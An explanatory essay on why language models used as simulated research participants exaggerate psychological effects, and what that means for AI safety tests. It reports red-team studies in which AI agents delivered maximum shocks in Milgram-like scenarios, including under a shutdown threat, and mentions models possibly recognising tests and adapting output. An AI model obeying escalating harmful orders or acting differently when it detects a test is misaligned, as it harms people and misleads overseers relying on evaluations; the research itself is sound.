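# Why simulated agents may exaggerate textbook psychological effects, and what that means for AI safety tests

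## Simulated participants, textbook effects and how an effect is measured

A simulated participant is a large language model that researchers prompt to answer as a human subject in a study would. The model is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Social scientists hope to pilot experiments cheaply this way. AI safety researchers put language models through some of the same experiments, but to learn how the models themselves behave under pressure. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) reviews earlier replications and notes that psychological effects are often larger when models supply the answers than when people do.

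In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran an obedience experiment at Yale in which 65% of participants followed a scientist's instructions to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks of up to 450 volts. Ziv Ben-Zion, a brain researcher at the University of Haifa, and other Israeli researchers have since put AI agents in the participants' role, using two versions of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model Kimi. Ben-Zion told CTech in an interview, *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*, that they ran the scenario eighty times and 79% of the agents continued to the last shock.

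AI agents may be more obedient than people, but the 79% has other possible explanations. Nearly every introductory psychology course covers Milgram, so the models' training text almost certainly describes the experiment and its ending many times, and an agent may just be reproducing that ending. Or a single model's answers may be so alike that a mild tendency produces near-unanimity. There may also be no real difference between agents and people. Milgram's 65% comes from forty men, and even if the eighty runs are treated as eighty independent subjects, which is generous, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between 79% and 65% runs from about −3 to +31 percentage points.

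When a model refused on the grounds that it was an AI, the researchers told it to imagine that it was human. This makes the 79% even harder to interpret, because it is unclear whether the figure describes how AI agents behave or a model's prediction of what a person would do.

### How researchers make a simulated participant

*Position* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines a social simulation as the use of a language model to generate data that researchers can treat "as if it were behavioral data collected from human research subjects". The prompt contains the instructions, stimulus (a scenario, a text, an offer of money) and question that a human subject would see. Many researchers add a description of a person, such as "You are a 40-year old Hispanic man", so that the answers vary roughly as a population's would. Others include only a name that hints at who the person is. In a more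 elaborate version, one team interviewed 1,052 Americans and put each transcript into the prompt of a separate simulated participant.

A language model answers by assigning a probability to each possible next word and drawing from those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Researchers therefore run each prompt many times or read the probabilities directly. Anthis and colleagues warn that small changes to a prompt's wording can alter the output considerably, and that an explicit demographic label can push the model towards a stereotype of the group.

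Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, applied the method to Milgram's experiment with a model of the GPT-3 generation, now long out of date. They created a hundred participants by combining "Mr." and "Ms." with ten common surnames from each of five racial groups. Every session began with a written description of the laboratory. At each of the 30 shock levels, the program added the voltage, the learner's response and the participant's name, and the model wrote what that person did next. A second prompt had the model classify the sentence as a shock or a refusal. After a refusal, the program inserted one of the experimenter's stock replies. The session ended early if the participant kept refusing after all of these replies, or if the model described the participant as stopping the experiment.

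Seventy-five of the hundred simulated participants went to 450 volts, compared with 26 of Milgram's 40 people. Of the 25 who stopped early, 23 did so after the 300-volt level, where the learner starts pounding on the wall. The ten-point difference from the human rate is again well within what chance could produce with a human sample of forty. The simulated participants also vary much less than Milgram's forty men did, since Ms. Wagner and Mr. Lopez differ only in title, surname and random variation in the model's output.

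### Three uses of a model

The 75% from Aher and colleagues and the 79% from Ben-Zion measure different things, because the researchers used the models for different purposes. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) distinguishes replications that aim to understand the AI systems themselves from the many that implicitly treat AI agents as substitutes for human participants. Safety testing adds another use, in which a model plays a person in a test of some other model. What counts as a correct result depends on how the model is being used.

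Aher and colleagues used the model as a stand-in for people. Ms. Wagner is a character, and the simulation isn't meant to show whether the model itself would shock anyone. Its results should be compared with human behaviour in the same experiment, preferably in the same population. If 65% of people obey, a simulation in which 75% obey is off by ten points, and so is one in which 55% obey. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* sets a practical standard for this use, which is whether data from a model support the same hypothesis tests as data from people. A simulation can fail that standard even if each answer looks plausible.

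A model under test is the AI system whose conduct a safety test is meant to measure. In *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026) put eleven openly available models in the role of the person giving shocks, because companies now deploy such models as agents that take long series of instructions. The 65% obedience rate among Milgram's participants is nearly irrelevant here, because matching it would not make a model safer. The tester needs to know whether the model behaves in the test as it does in real use, for example when an agent that orders supplies for a hospital receives a chain of instructions that grow steadily more harmful. Exaggeration would mean that the model does more harm in the test than in real use.

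A simulated user is a language model that plays a person dealing with the model under test. Suppose a developer worries that its chatbot might talk lonely people out of seeing their friends. Recruiting lonely people for that experiment would be slow and possibly cruel, so the developer has a second model play the lonely person and lets the two converse. The right comparison for the second model is human behaviour, as with a stand-in, but the consequences of an error are different. A simulated user who gives way more easily than a real one would make the chatbot look more dangerous than it is; a stubborn one would make it look safer. (The experimenter and the learner in the study by Pihlakas and Dagohoy are not simulated users in this sense. They are fixed scripts, with no language model behind them.)

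Ben-Zion's study treats its agents both as models under test and as stand-ins for human participants. He concludes that AI agents can carry out dangerous actions, which is a claim about models under test. But the instruction to imagine being human pushes the agents towards acting as stand-ins, and the comparison with 65% only makes sense for stand-ins.

### The human experiments

The stand-in and the simulated user are both judged against human behaviour, so it matters what people did. Milgram's participants in *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963) were forty men aged 20 to 50 who believed they were helping with a study of memory. A rigged draw made each of them the "teacher" and made a confederate, someone secretly working with the experimenter, the "learner". The teacher sat at a shock generator with 30 switches, from 15 to 450 volts, and the experimenter told him to move up one switch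 after every wrong answer. The learner received no shocks, although each teacher had felt a real 45-volt shock beforehand, as Robbins describes in *Milgram's subjects were never aligned*. When a teacher balked, the experimenter worked through four prods, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on". Every teacher went to at least 300 volts, 14 stopped between there and the last switch, and 26 (65%) threw the last switch.

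That 65% comes from one of more than twenty versions of the experiment that Milgram ran, most of them with forty people or fewer. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled the 21 versions in which obedience meant continuing to the maximum shock, and found a rate of 43.6% across 740 participants. The rate was 1 in 40 when the teacher could choose the shock level, 16 in 40 when the learner was in the same room, and 37 in 40 when somebody else pressed the switch. A simulation can therefore look exaggerated or accurate depending on which version supplies the human baseline, meaning the human result the simulation is compared with.

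There is also some doubt about whether Milgram's outcome measures obedience. He counted a teacher as obedient if he reached the last switch, whatever else he did. David Kaposi and David Sumeghy reviewed 136 of the audio recordings and, by Robbins's account, found that the "obedient" teachers broke the rules of the memory task more often than those who eventually refused, with violation rates of 48.4% and 30.6%. Many read out the next question while the learner was still protesting, which made another wrong answer almost certain. Reaching the last switch is still a usable measure for comparing a simulation with people, provided that it is applied to both.

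Ethics rules now prevent a full repetition of Milgram's experiment. Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, recruited seventy adults and stopped each session just after 150 volts, the point at which the learner first protests aloud in the version he copied. *Obedience to Authority*, by Uzelac and Yang, reports that 70% were willing to go past that point, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's matching version, a difference that was not statistically significant. Burger chose 150 volts because 79% of Milgram's participants who passed it continued to 450 volts. If the same share had held in 2006, about 55% of Burger's participants would have reached 450 volts, but that is an extrapolation. His 70% is not directly comparable with Milgram's 65%, which is the share who went all the way to 450 volts.

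In the 1950s, Solomon Asch tested whether people conform to a group. A participant sees a line and has to say which of three others matches it in length, which people almost always get right when alone. Several confederates answer aloud first, and on the critical trials they all give the same wrong answer. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, report that Asch's 123 participants gave wrong answers on 36.8% of critical trials. The average over 44 strict replications was 25%. Their own replication in Bern, with five confederates to each participant, gave 33%, and paying participants for correct answers reduced that to 25%. About a third is a fair summary of the share of answers that were wrong, but it does not mean that a third of people always conform.

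Three further effects concern individual judgement. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) set a human baseline for each from the published literature before testing any models. Framing is the effect of wording on a choice when the options themselves stay the same. In the standard task, from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. One group chooses between saving 200 of them for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. The other group sees the same options described as deaths, so they choose between 400 people dying for certain and a one-in-three chance that nobody dies. People choose the certain option more often when the options are described as lives saved, and Bose puts the difference at about 50 percentage points.

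Anchoring is the influence of an arbitrary number on a later estimate. Suppose we ask some people whether a river is longer or shorter than 1,000 kilometres, and others whether it is longer or shorter than 3,000, before everyone estimates its length. If the median estimates are 1,500 and 2,480 kilometres, they differ by 980 kilometres, while the anchors differ by 2,000. The anchoring index is the first difference divided by the second, which here is 0.49, the same as the human baseline Bose uses. An index of 0 means that the anchor had no influence, and 1 means that the estimates differ by as much as the anchors do.

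The sunk cost effect is the tendency to continue something because of what one has already put into it, even when its prospects no longer justify continuing. A typical task describes a struggling business project and asks participants whether to continue it, but tells only some of them that the firm has already spent heavily on it. In Bose's baseline, mentioning the earlier spending raises the share who choose to continue by about 35 percentage points.

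### Rates, differences and Cohen's *d*

These results come in different currencies, and a claim that a model exaggerates depends on the one in use. A rate is the share of participants who did a certain thing, such as the 65% who reached 450 volts. An effect size states how far a treatment moves an outcome, so it needs two conditions to compare. The plainest effect size is the raw difference between the two averages, or between two rates, in the units of the original measurement. Cohen's *d* divides that difference by the spread of answers within the conditions:

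$$d = \frac{M_{\text{treatment}} - M_{\text{control}}}{s}$$

Here each $M$ is the average in one condition, and $s$ is the standard deviation within conditions, which measures how far individual answers typically are from their own condition's average. Researchers like *d* because it lets them compare studies that use different scales.

In an invented example, participants read either a neutral text or an emotional appeal and then rate, from 0 to 10, how willing they are to donate to a charity.

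| | Neutral text | Emotional appeal | Standard deviation | Raw difference | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Simulated participants | 4.0 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Exaggeration is the simulated effect size divided by the human one, when that ratio is above 1. The simulated participants exaggerate the effect by a factor of 1.5 in raw units but by a factor of 3 in Cohen's *d*. The factors differ because Cohen's *d* divides the raw difference in means by the standard deviation, which is half as large for the simulated answers as for the human ones. Readers of a claim that a model tripled an effect therefore need to know whether the effect was measured in raw units or in Cohen's *d*.

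Milgram's 65% obedience rate has no control condition, so it isn't an effect by itself, though it is often called one. Measuring the effect of authority requires a comparison with another version of the experiment, such as the one in which teachers chose the shock level themselves. Haslam and colleagues list 25 obedient participants out of 40 for the version with a protesting learner and a directive experimenter, and 1 out of 40 for the free-choice version, a difference of 60 points. A simulation that gave 75% and 15% for the same two versions would show a higher rate of obedience than people but the same effect of authority. Rates also can't exceed 100%, so a simulation can exaggerate a human rate of 65% by a factor of at most 1.54, whereas Asch's 36.8% leaves room for a factor of 2.7.

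How exaggerated a simulated effect looks also depends on the choice of human baseline. Published effects tend to shrink when other researchers repeat the study. A simulated conformity rate of 50% would be 1.4 times Asch's original result but twice the average of the later replications. The model therefore looks less exaggerated when compared with the original result, which is probably also the figure that appears most often in its training data.

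### Contamination and red-team tests

Contamination means that a model's training text includes the experiment that researchers are running, or its results. This is almost certain for the studies above. Aher and colleagues wanted their simulations to be free of earlier data about each experiment, but they concede that this is hard to ensure with a model that others have trained on a massive body of text. That text contains mostly retellings of the experiments, and the retellings are selective. Nine of Milgram's versions did not appear in any of the ten social psychology textbooks that Haslam and colleagues surveyed. *Manufacturing Pessimism* argues that readers have come to see the shock experiments as a parable of moral collapse under authority. A model that repeated this parable would overstate the obedience rate, which was 43.6% over 21 versions. However, contamination alone does not show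 that a model is repeating anything. Outsiders can seldom search the training text, so they have to look for signs in the model's behaviour, for example by comparing its responses to the familiar version of a task and to a new version with the same structure but invented content.

A red-team test is a safety test that puts a model under pressure or temptation to see whether it does harm. The tester might offer the model a forbidden shortcut, have an apparent superior order it to do something dangerous, or threaten it. Pihlakas and Dagohoy threatened the model in half of their conditions, replacing Milgram's final prod with "I will need to shut you down unless you comply". The threat is new, but the generator, the learner and the escalating shocks come from one of the most retold experiments in psychology, so contamination can affect a red-team test as easily as a social scientist's simulation.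 The models that companies deploy as agents will mostly face pressure in settings that no textbook describes.

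## How far simulated effects exceed human ones

Much of what researchers now say about exaggerated effects comes from one project at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, used simulated participants to repeat 156 published experiments. In each experiment, participants read about an invented situation and say what they would think or do in it. The June 2025 version covers GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study* reports nearly 700 statistical tests of main effects and more than 160 of interactions. A main effect is the average effect of one treatment. An interaction means that the effect of one treatment depends on another, for instance if an apology calms angry customers only when a manager delivers it.

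Depending on the model, the simulations reproduced 73 to 81% of the main effects and 46 to 63% of the interactions. The simulated effects were about two to three times as large as the human ones on the Fisher z scale. Where the human study found no significant effect, the simulations produced a significant one 68 to 83% of the time. If there were no real effect, about 5% of tests would be significant by chance, though some of the human studies may have been too small to detect a real effect.

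The experiments came from the previous ten years of five psychology and management journals, so most of them tested effects far too obscure to count as textbook effects. The exaggeration therefore isn't limited to famous findings.

### Fisher z, and what "replicated" leaves out

Fisher z starts from the correlation $r$ between the condition a participant was in and the answer that participant gave. A correlation of 0 means that the condition makes no difference, and 1 means that it determines the answer completely. Because $r$ can't go above 1, large effects bunch together at the top of the scale. Fisher's formula stretches the scale out again:

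$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

The sampling error of $z$ depends almost entirely on the number of participants, which makes $z$ convenient for averaging over many experiments. For two groups of equal size, $r = d/\sqrt{d^2+4}$, so we can convert $z$ back to Cohen's *d*. A human effect of *d* = 0.5 corresponds to $r$ = 0.24 and $z$ = 0.25. Doubling that $z$ gives a *d* of about 1.0, and tripling it gives about 1.6. So for effects of ordinary size, "two to three times" means nearly the same in $z$ as in *d*.

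Fisher z, like Cohen's *d*, depends on both the difference between conditions and the spread of answers within them. Li Ning, who led the Tsinghua team, thinks both contribute to the larger simulated effects. He told the university that repeated calls to one model are still calls to the same model, "yielding bigger between-group differences and smaller within-group differences". When a model gave identical answers on every run, his team rewrote the materials, added explanations and set constraints meant to imitate a varied population. The two-to-threefold figure comes from results obtained after these changes.

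A replication rate of 73 to 81% is compatible with a threefold error in effect size because researchers usually count a finding as replicated when the new result is in the same direction and statistically significant. With 100 participants in each condition, any *d* above roughly 0.28 is significant, with no upper limit. If the human effect was 0.3, a simulated effect of 0.3, 0.9 or even 9 would count as a replication.

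Yeykelis, Pichai and colleagues (2024), in *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication*, used this criterion on 133 findings about marketing messages, from 45 experiments in the *Journal of Marketing*. They created 19,447 simulated participants with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, matched each sample to the ages, sexes and occupations in the original, and showed the model the same pictures and text. The simulations reproduced 84 of 111 main effects (76%) and 6 of 22 interactions (27%), rates that carry no information about size. Strong human results were easier to reproduce: the simulations matched 54 of the 65 findings with a human *p* value below 0.001, but only 21 of the 37 weaker significant ones. Of the 24 findings for which the human *p* value was above 0.1, the simulations turned 14 into significant effects. That is a somewhat lower share than at Tsinghua, from a small number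 of cases. (Yeykelis and colleagues cite the Tsinghua project as having found diminished effects. It found enlarged ones.)

### Current models

On the best recent evidence, the successors to GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are further from human effect sizes than those models were. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) ran 15 scenario experiments on several current models, using the Tsinghua protocol. They averaged the absolute gap between the simulated and human *d* for 25 effects from eight of the experiments. They also counted how often the simulated and human differences had the same direction, over 42 comparisons.

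| Model | Average error in Cohen's *d* | Same direction as in people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 3.90 | 79% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.96 | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.25 | 81% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.80 | 81% |
| Chiron | 0.22 | 90% |

These figures are errors, so they can't be read as ratios. If a model underestimates an effect but gets its sign right, the error can't exceed the human effect itself, and human effects in this kind of research are mostly well below 1. An average error of 3.9 therefore requires very large simulated effects, in one direction or the other.

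However, the average probably overstates the exaggeration in a typical experiment. In one of the studies, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each had a pair of conditions in which the answers did not vary at all. Cohen's *d* is then undefined because its denominator is zero, and when the answers vary only a little it can take almost any value. A few such cases among 25 would be enough to raise the mean, and a median would have been more informative. Ye and colleagues were also presenting their own model, Chiron, which is Qwen3.6 with further training on, among other things, artificial answers built to match the published human averages and spreads of 63 other experiments. Its low error at least shows that language models don't inevitably exaggerate effects. Chiron also reproduced 14 of the human null results, while the other four models reproduced two to five.

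As models' errors grow, the models also get better at the cruder task of predicting whether an effect exists. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) tested 11 models on nine laboratory experiments in operations management, the study of how firms handle stock, queues and suppliers. Larger and newer models reproduced more of the hypothesis tests. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) failed to reproduce six of the nine experiments, while the 72-billion version reproduced seven. Judged by replication rates alone, simulated participants would seem to be steadily becoming more like people.

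One good counterexample among recent models comes from a single experiment in which 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. For 244 of them, each headline carried an AI-generated label such as "Inaccurate" or "Somewhat Accurate". *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* reports the effect of the labels as partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that the labels account for after the effects of political affiliation are removed. It was 0.003 for people, 0.002 for GPT-5.2, 0.001 for Google's Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) and 0.168 for Meta's Llama 3.2 (3 billion).

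Llama's partial eta squared is 56 times the human one. This ratio is far larger than any from Tsinghua, but it is inflated because partial eta squared is a squared quantity. Converted roughly to Cohen's *d*, the human effect is 0.11 and Llama's is 0.9, about eight times as large. GPT-5.2's is 0.09, slightly smaller than the human effect.

Here the most capable model produced an effect close to the human one in size and the weakest model exaggerated it, the reverse of what Ye and colleagues found. The experiments differ in ways that could matter. The headline study gave each simulated participant the affiliation of a real respondent, and often that person's age, gender and education. The headlines also varied, and both kinds of variation could make the ratings vary. But this is one experiment with a tiny human effect, so I would put more weight on the 25 effects, despite the outliers among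 them.

### Moral choices

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, asked a range of models either to imitate people's decisions in realistic dilemmas or to advise on them. The results are therefore relevant both to models standing in for people and to models' own conduct. An earlier version, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, describes the first study, which compared the models with a representative US sample of 285 people on 22 dilemmas. Some dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, and others set cost-benefit reasoning against a moral rule.

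In the dilemmas about rules, both people and the models showed omission bias, but the models exaggerated it. Omission bias is the preference for letting harm happen over causing it, even when acting would do less harm overall. A second study with 490 people gave the same result.

Two other differences fit the word "exaggeration" less well. The models were more altruistic than people in the dilemmas about self-interest, which is a shift in the general level of their answers. Cheung and colleagues also found that every model except GPT-4o leaned towards answering "no", regardless of what "no" meant. If a nurse discovered a colleague's mistake, a model with this lean would advise against reporting it when asked "Should she report it?", and against silence when asked "Should she keep quiet?". People show no such pattern, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral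 advice*. Because the human effect is about zero, the models' effect can't be expressed as a multiple of it, and it makes more sense to call this a new bias than an exaggerated one.

### Which human result to compare with

The Tsinghua team, Yeykelis and colleagues, and Ye and colleagues all compared their simulations with the results in the original papers, which are often too large. Suppose a treatment moves people by *d* = 0.2, and many teams test it with 50 participants in each condition. In samples of that size, a difference has to reach about 0.4 to be statistically significant. If journals print only the significant results, every printed estimate is at least about twice the true effect.

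When the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies, the effects were systematically smaller than the originals, according to *How can we make sound replication decisions* (Davis-Stober et al., 2025). In earlier replication projects, effects shrank by about half on average, according to *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026). The latter paper's own project repeated 274 claims from 164 papers, and the median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10. In psychology it fell from 0.29 to 0.11, and in business research from 0.24 to 0.10. Some of that fall was to be expected, because the team repeated only positive results.

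A simulation that matched the original effect size exactly would still be about two and a half times too large compared with a typical replication. But models learning from an inflated literature can't explain the Tsinghua figures, because those already compare the simulations with the inflated originals. If the original correlation is 0.25 ($z$ = 0.26), a simulated effect two to three times as large has a $z$ of 0.51 to 0.77. That is five to eight times the effect in a replication with a correlation of 0.10. This comparison is rough because the two sets of experiments are different, but using replications as a better human baseline makes the exaggeration look worse.

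One can also argue that the human data are the less accurate measure. People skim instructions and get distracted, which adds noise and shrinks the standardised effect. Cui and colleagues allow that cleaner data could explain the significant effects that appeared in simulations but not in people. Yeykelis and colleagues go further and suggest that simulated samples could one day be the better standard for representativeness. That may hold for testing whether a psychological mechanism exists, but a forecast of what people will do has to account for their distraction.

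Many Labs 2 repeated 28 psychology studies on a large scale, so individual effects can be checked against both baselines. In *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) ran 14 of those studies on GPT-3.5, about 1,000 times each. The model is obsolete, but the comparison shows how much the result depends on the choice of baseline. All figures are Cohen's *d*.

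| Effect | Original | Many Labs 2 | GPT-3.5 | Ratio to original | Ratio to Many Labs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less-is-better | 0.69 | 0.78 | 9.25 | 13.4 | 11.9 |
| False consensus (traffic fine) | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.27 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Consumerism and trust | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| Choosing versus rejecting | 0.35 | −0.13 | 2.11 | 6.0 | opposite sign |

The consumerism study tested whether calling people "consumers" rather than "individuals" changed how much they trusted others to save water. GPT-3.5's effect of 0.11 was almost the same as the one in the Many Labs 2 replication, though far below the original 0.87. If the model had produced 0.87, it would have matched the original but exaggerated the replicated effect sevenfold.

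The baseline matters much less for the less-is-better effect, in which a gift that is expensive for its kind, such as a fine scarf, seems more generous than a cheap coat that costs more. People showed the effect at about the same strength both times, and GPT-3.5 overstated it twelve- or thirteenfold. By the usual criterion, the less-is-better result still counts as a successful replication, while the consumerism result counts as a failure because 0.11 was just short of significance.

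Evidence is mixed on whether simulated results generally match original studies or their replications. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) reports that simulated samples seldom reproduced findings that had failed to replicate in people, which would make simulation useful for spotting weak research. Wong and Maier's pilot on Many Labs 2, in *Human vs. Large Language Model-Based Sampling*, was much less encouraging. For studies that had failed to replicate in people, their simulations matched the replication in 14.3% of cases when each simulated participant had a persona, and in none without personas. The choosing-versus-rejecting effect in the table is one that failed to replicate in people, yet GPT-3.5 reproduced it at six times the original size.

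A large replication, where one exists, is the better baseline for judging simulated agents as stand-ins for people, because its results are closer to what people actually do. Most of the 156 Tsinghua experiments may have no such replication, in which case the two-to-threefold figure is best read as a comparison with the published literature.

### Where the exaggeration is largest and smallest

Ranking kinds of study by how much they exaggerate requires combining results from different projects, and some kinds are represented by only one experiment. The largest ratios of simulated to human effects come from short scenarios in which the model strongly favors one answer, so almost all runs within each condition agree. The less-is-better effect is the clearest case. Giving the model personas reduces the exaggeration somewhat. In Wong and Maier's pilot, personas made the variance of the answers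 2.4 times as large, which raises the standard deviation by a factor of 1.55. If the raw differences stayed the same, Cohen's *d* would fall by about a third, so a twelvefold exaggeration would still be about eightfold.

Ratios also become very large when the human effect is close to zero, as with Llama's response to the credibility labels. The absolute error can still be modest in such cases, so it helps to look at both measures.

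Simulations tend to understate effects that depend on who the participant is. In the headline experiment, people rated headlines that suited their own political side about half a point higher than headlines that suited the other side. GPT-5.2 reproduced 86% of that gap, Gemma 36%, and Llama none of it. The same simulated Llama participants exaggerated another effect in that experiment eightfold. The models also fail to reproduce interactions more often than they overstate them, though the low reproduction rates are partly due to the weakness of many of the human findings.

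Experiments on race, gender and ethics are a further exception. They replicated significantly less often at Tsinghua, and Li Ning reports that the models tended to pick ethically safe answers even when prompted to ignore social norms. If nearly every simulated manager treats two job applicants alike, an experiment on discrimination will show less of it than exists among people.

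## The case that models repeat findings they have read

Models may exaggerate these effects because they have read about them. *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research* warns that training text can contain many of the tasks psychologists use, so a model may answer from memory when researchers want it to work out what people would do.

Textbooks, lecture notes and exam questions repeatedly describe famous experiments such as Milgram's obedience study, nearly always along with the results. When a researcher writes a prompt with the same laboratory, shock generator and instructions, the model gives a high probability to whatever usually followed such passages in its training text. The simulated participant therefore does what Milgram's participants did, even if the model has no tendency to obey.

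Repetition in the training text greatly increases a model's advantage on questions it has already seen. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers inserted test questions into the training text of a small model with about a billion parameters. The model's advantage on those questions was about one percentage point when they appeared four times, and 19 points when they appeared 144 times. Milgram's experiment surely appears in public text far more than 144 times, while a scenario from a management journal may appear in little more than its own paper.

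Models have also learned the materials psychologists use. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four widely used questionnaires and found that they could recall the items and how they are scored, and could adjust their answers to reach a target score. A model that can do this when asked could presumably also adjust its answers to match an experiment's expected result, but this ability doesn't show that it does so unasked.

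A model could learn a number from what it has read, a story about how participants behave, or a general sense of what experimenters hope to find. These possibilities lead to different predictions, and some explain exaggeration better than others.

### Recalling the figure

In the simplest version, the model has read that 65% of Milgram's participants went to 450 volts, and it repeats that figure. One can check for this kind of memory by asking the model for the number. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), researchers gave an AI agent a paper's reference and main claim, without the data, and asked for the effect size. If the answer fell within 0.05 of the published Cohen's *d*, they flagged the study as potentially contaminated. The check is crude, because an agent that guessed 0.4 for every paper would sometimes be right by luck, and a model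 that can state a figure on request won't necessarily use it when answering as Ms. Wagner.

Recall alone would reproduce the published figures, but the Tsinghua simulations exceeded them, so something else would have to enlarge the effect. Suppose a textbook reports that 70% of people choose the certain option when a problem describes lives saved, and 20% when it describes deaths. To reproduce this, the model has to choose the certain option in 70% of runs in the first condition and 20% in the second. If it recalls the finding correctly but gives every simulated participant the majority answer, the rates become 100% and 0%, and the effect doubles from 50 percentage points to 100.

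### Acting out the script

A model may instead have learned a story about what participants do. A story is more likely than a figure to overstate an effect, because it tends to describe a typical participant. Nearly two-thirds of the answers on Asch's critical trials were correct, but retellings of the study are mostly about the people who conformed.

A transcript from Aher and colleagues may contain traces of accounts of Milgram's experiment that the model had read. Their prompts followed the version in which the learner pounds on the wall and then falls silent. At 345 volts, the program inserted a statement that the learner made no audible noise, but the model wrote that the participant, Mr. Lopez, was growing uncomfortable with "the learner's screams of pain". The learner does cry out in other versions of the experiment, and the model may have mixed in details from those versions. But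 screaming is common in stories about electric shocks, so this is weak evidence that the model was following Milgram in particular.

A model that has learned how participants in framing experiments behave can also apply that script to an invented crisis, where it has no textbook result to recall. Bose found a larger framing effect on invented content than on the textbook disease problem. He points out that this rules out recall of the textbook statistic, but not a more abstract script.

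### Guessing what the experimenter hopes to find

A model could also produce the expected result without having read about the experiment, by working out the hypothesis from the materials. Human participants do this too. In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, Orne (1962) called all the cues that convey an experiment's hypothesis to participants "demand characteristics". These cues include campus rumours, the wording of the recruitment notice, the laboratory and the procedure itself. For example, students who take the same test before and after a treatment can tell that the experimenter expects a change.

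Orne thought that most participants want to be "good subjects" and help the study succeed. Acquaintances he asked to do five push-ups as a favour wanted to know why, while people who had agreed to take part in an experiment asked where they should do them. In an informal pilot, his team gave people about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions, and told them to keep working. They were still working when the experimenter gave up after five and a half hours.

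A more formal experiment measured the effect of such cues alone. Participants in two groups each spent four hours alone in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich. One group signed release forms and had a red "panic button", as in studies of sensory deprivation. The ten people in the other group had no button and knew they were controls. Both groups experienced little deprivation, yet they differed on 13 of 14 measures in the direction expected from sensory deprivation. Six of those differences were significant at the lenient 10% level.

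Orne also used a control group that closely resembles simulated participants. He told people who could not enter hypnosis to act as if they had, in front of an experimenter who didn't know which subjects were pretending. These "simulating subjects" had to work out from the available cues how a hypnotised person would behave, and they fooled even well-trained hypnotists. A language model answering as a human participant must also infer how that person would behave, since it has only a description of the treatment. Orne concluded that if the pretenders behave like the real subjects, demand characteristics could explain the real subjects' behaviour, but the match doesn't prove that they do.

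*LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) suggests that models may recognise that they are in a test and adapt their output. This could produce larger effects in models than in people. Human subjects differ in how well they guess the hypothesis, and according to Orne, those who find it too obvious may try so hard to be honest that their answers shift away from it. A model may not hold back in the same way.

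Most of the Tsinghua experiments are obscure, which is a problem for the contamination view. The best defense of that view is that models can guess results they haven't read. A model may never have seen a particular study of apologies to angry customers, but it has read plenty of research in which an apology helps. If a short scenario emphasizes a manager's apology, the expected result isn't hard to guess.

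### Participants who see only one condition

However, a simulated participant usually has less to guess from than this suggests. Gui and Toubia (2023) point out in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* that researchers normally keep simulated participants blind to the design, as they do human ones. Each prompt describes one condition without mentioning that others exist.

Gui and Toubia found that when a model is blind to an experiment's design, changing one variable can unintentionally change others. They asked GPT-4o-mini whether a customer would buy each of 40 grocery products, at prices from zero to twice the normal one. Raising the price also raised the model's estimates of what the customer had paid last time and what competing products cost, which would both stay the same in a real experiment. Among about 1,000 human respondents, purchases fell as the price rose,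 but the simulated purchases first rose and then fell. These unintended changes may make a simulated effect too large, too small or the wrong shape, even if the model is not repeating a finding from its training data.

They then revealed the design in a new prompt, telling the model that the price was random, what its range was, and that the customer would see only one price. The average error in the predicted purchase probability fell from 0.53 to 0.40 for GPT-4o-mini, and it fell for every other model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%.

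The result is weak evidence against the idea that models exaggerate because they guess the hypothesis. If they do guess it, revealing the design might be expected to increase the exaggeration. But the new prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert who predicts customers. And a hint about the hypothesis would have helped in this experiment, because the blind simulation had not reproduced the familiar pattern of people buying less at higher prices. A better test would reveal the design of an experiment whose effect the blind simulation already overstates.

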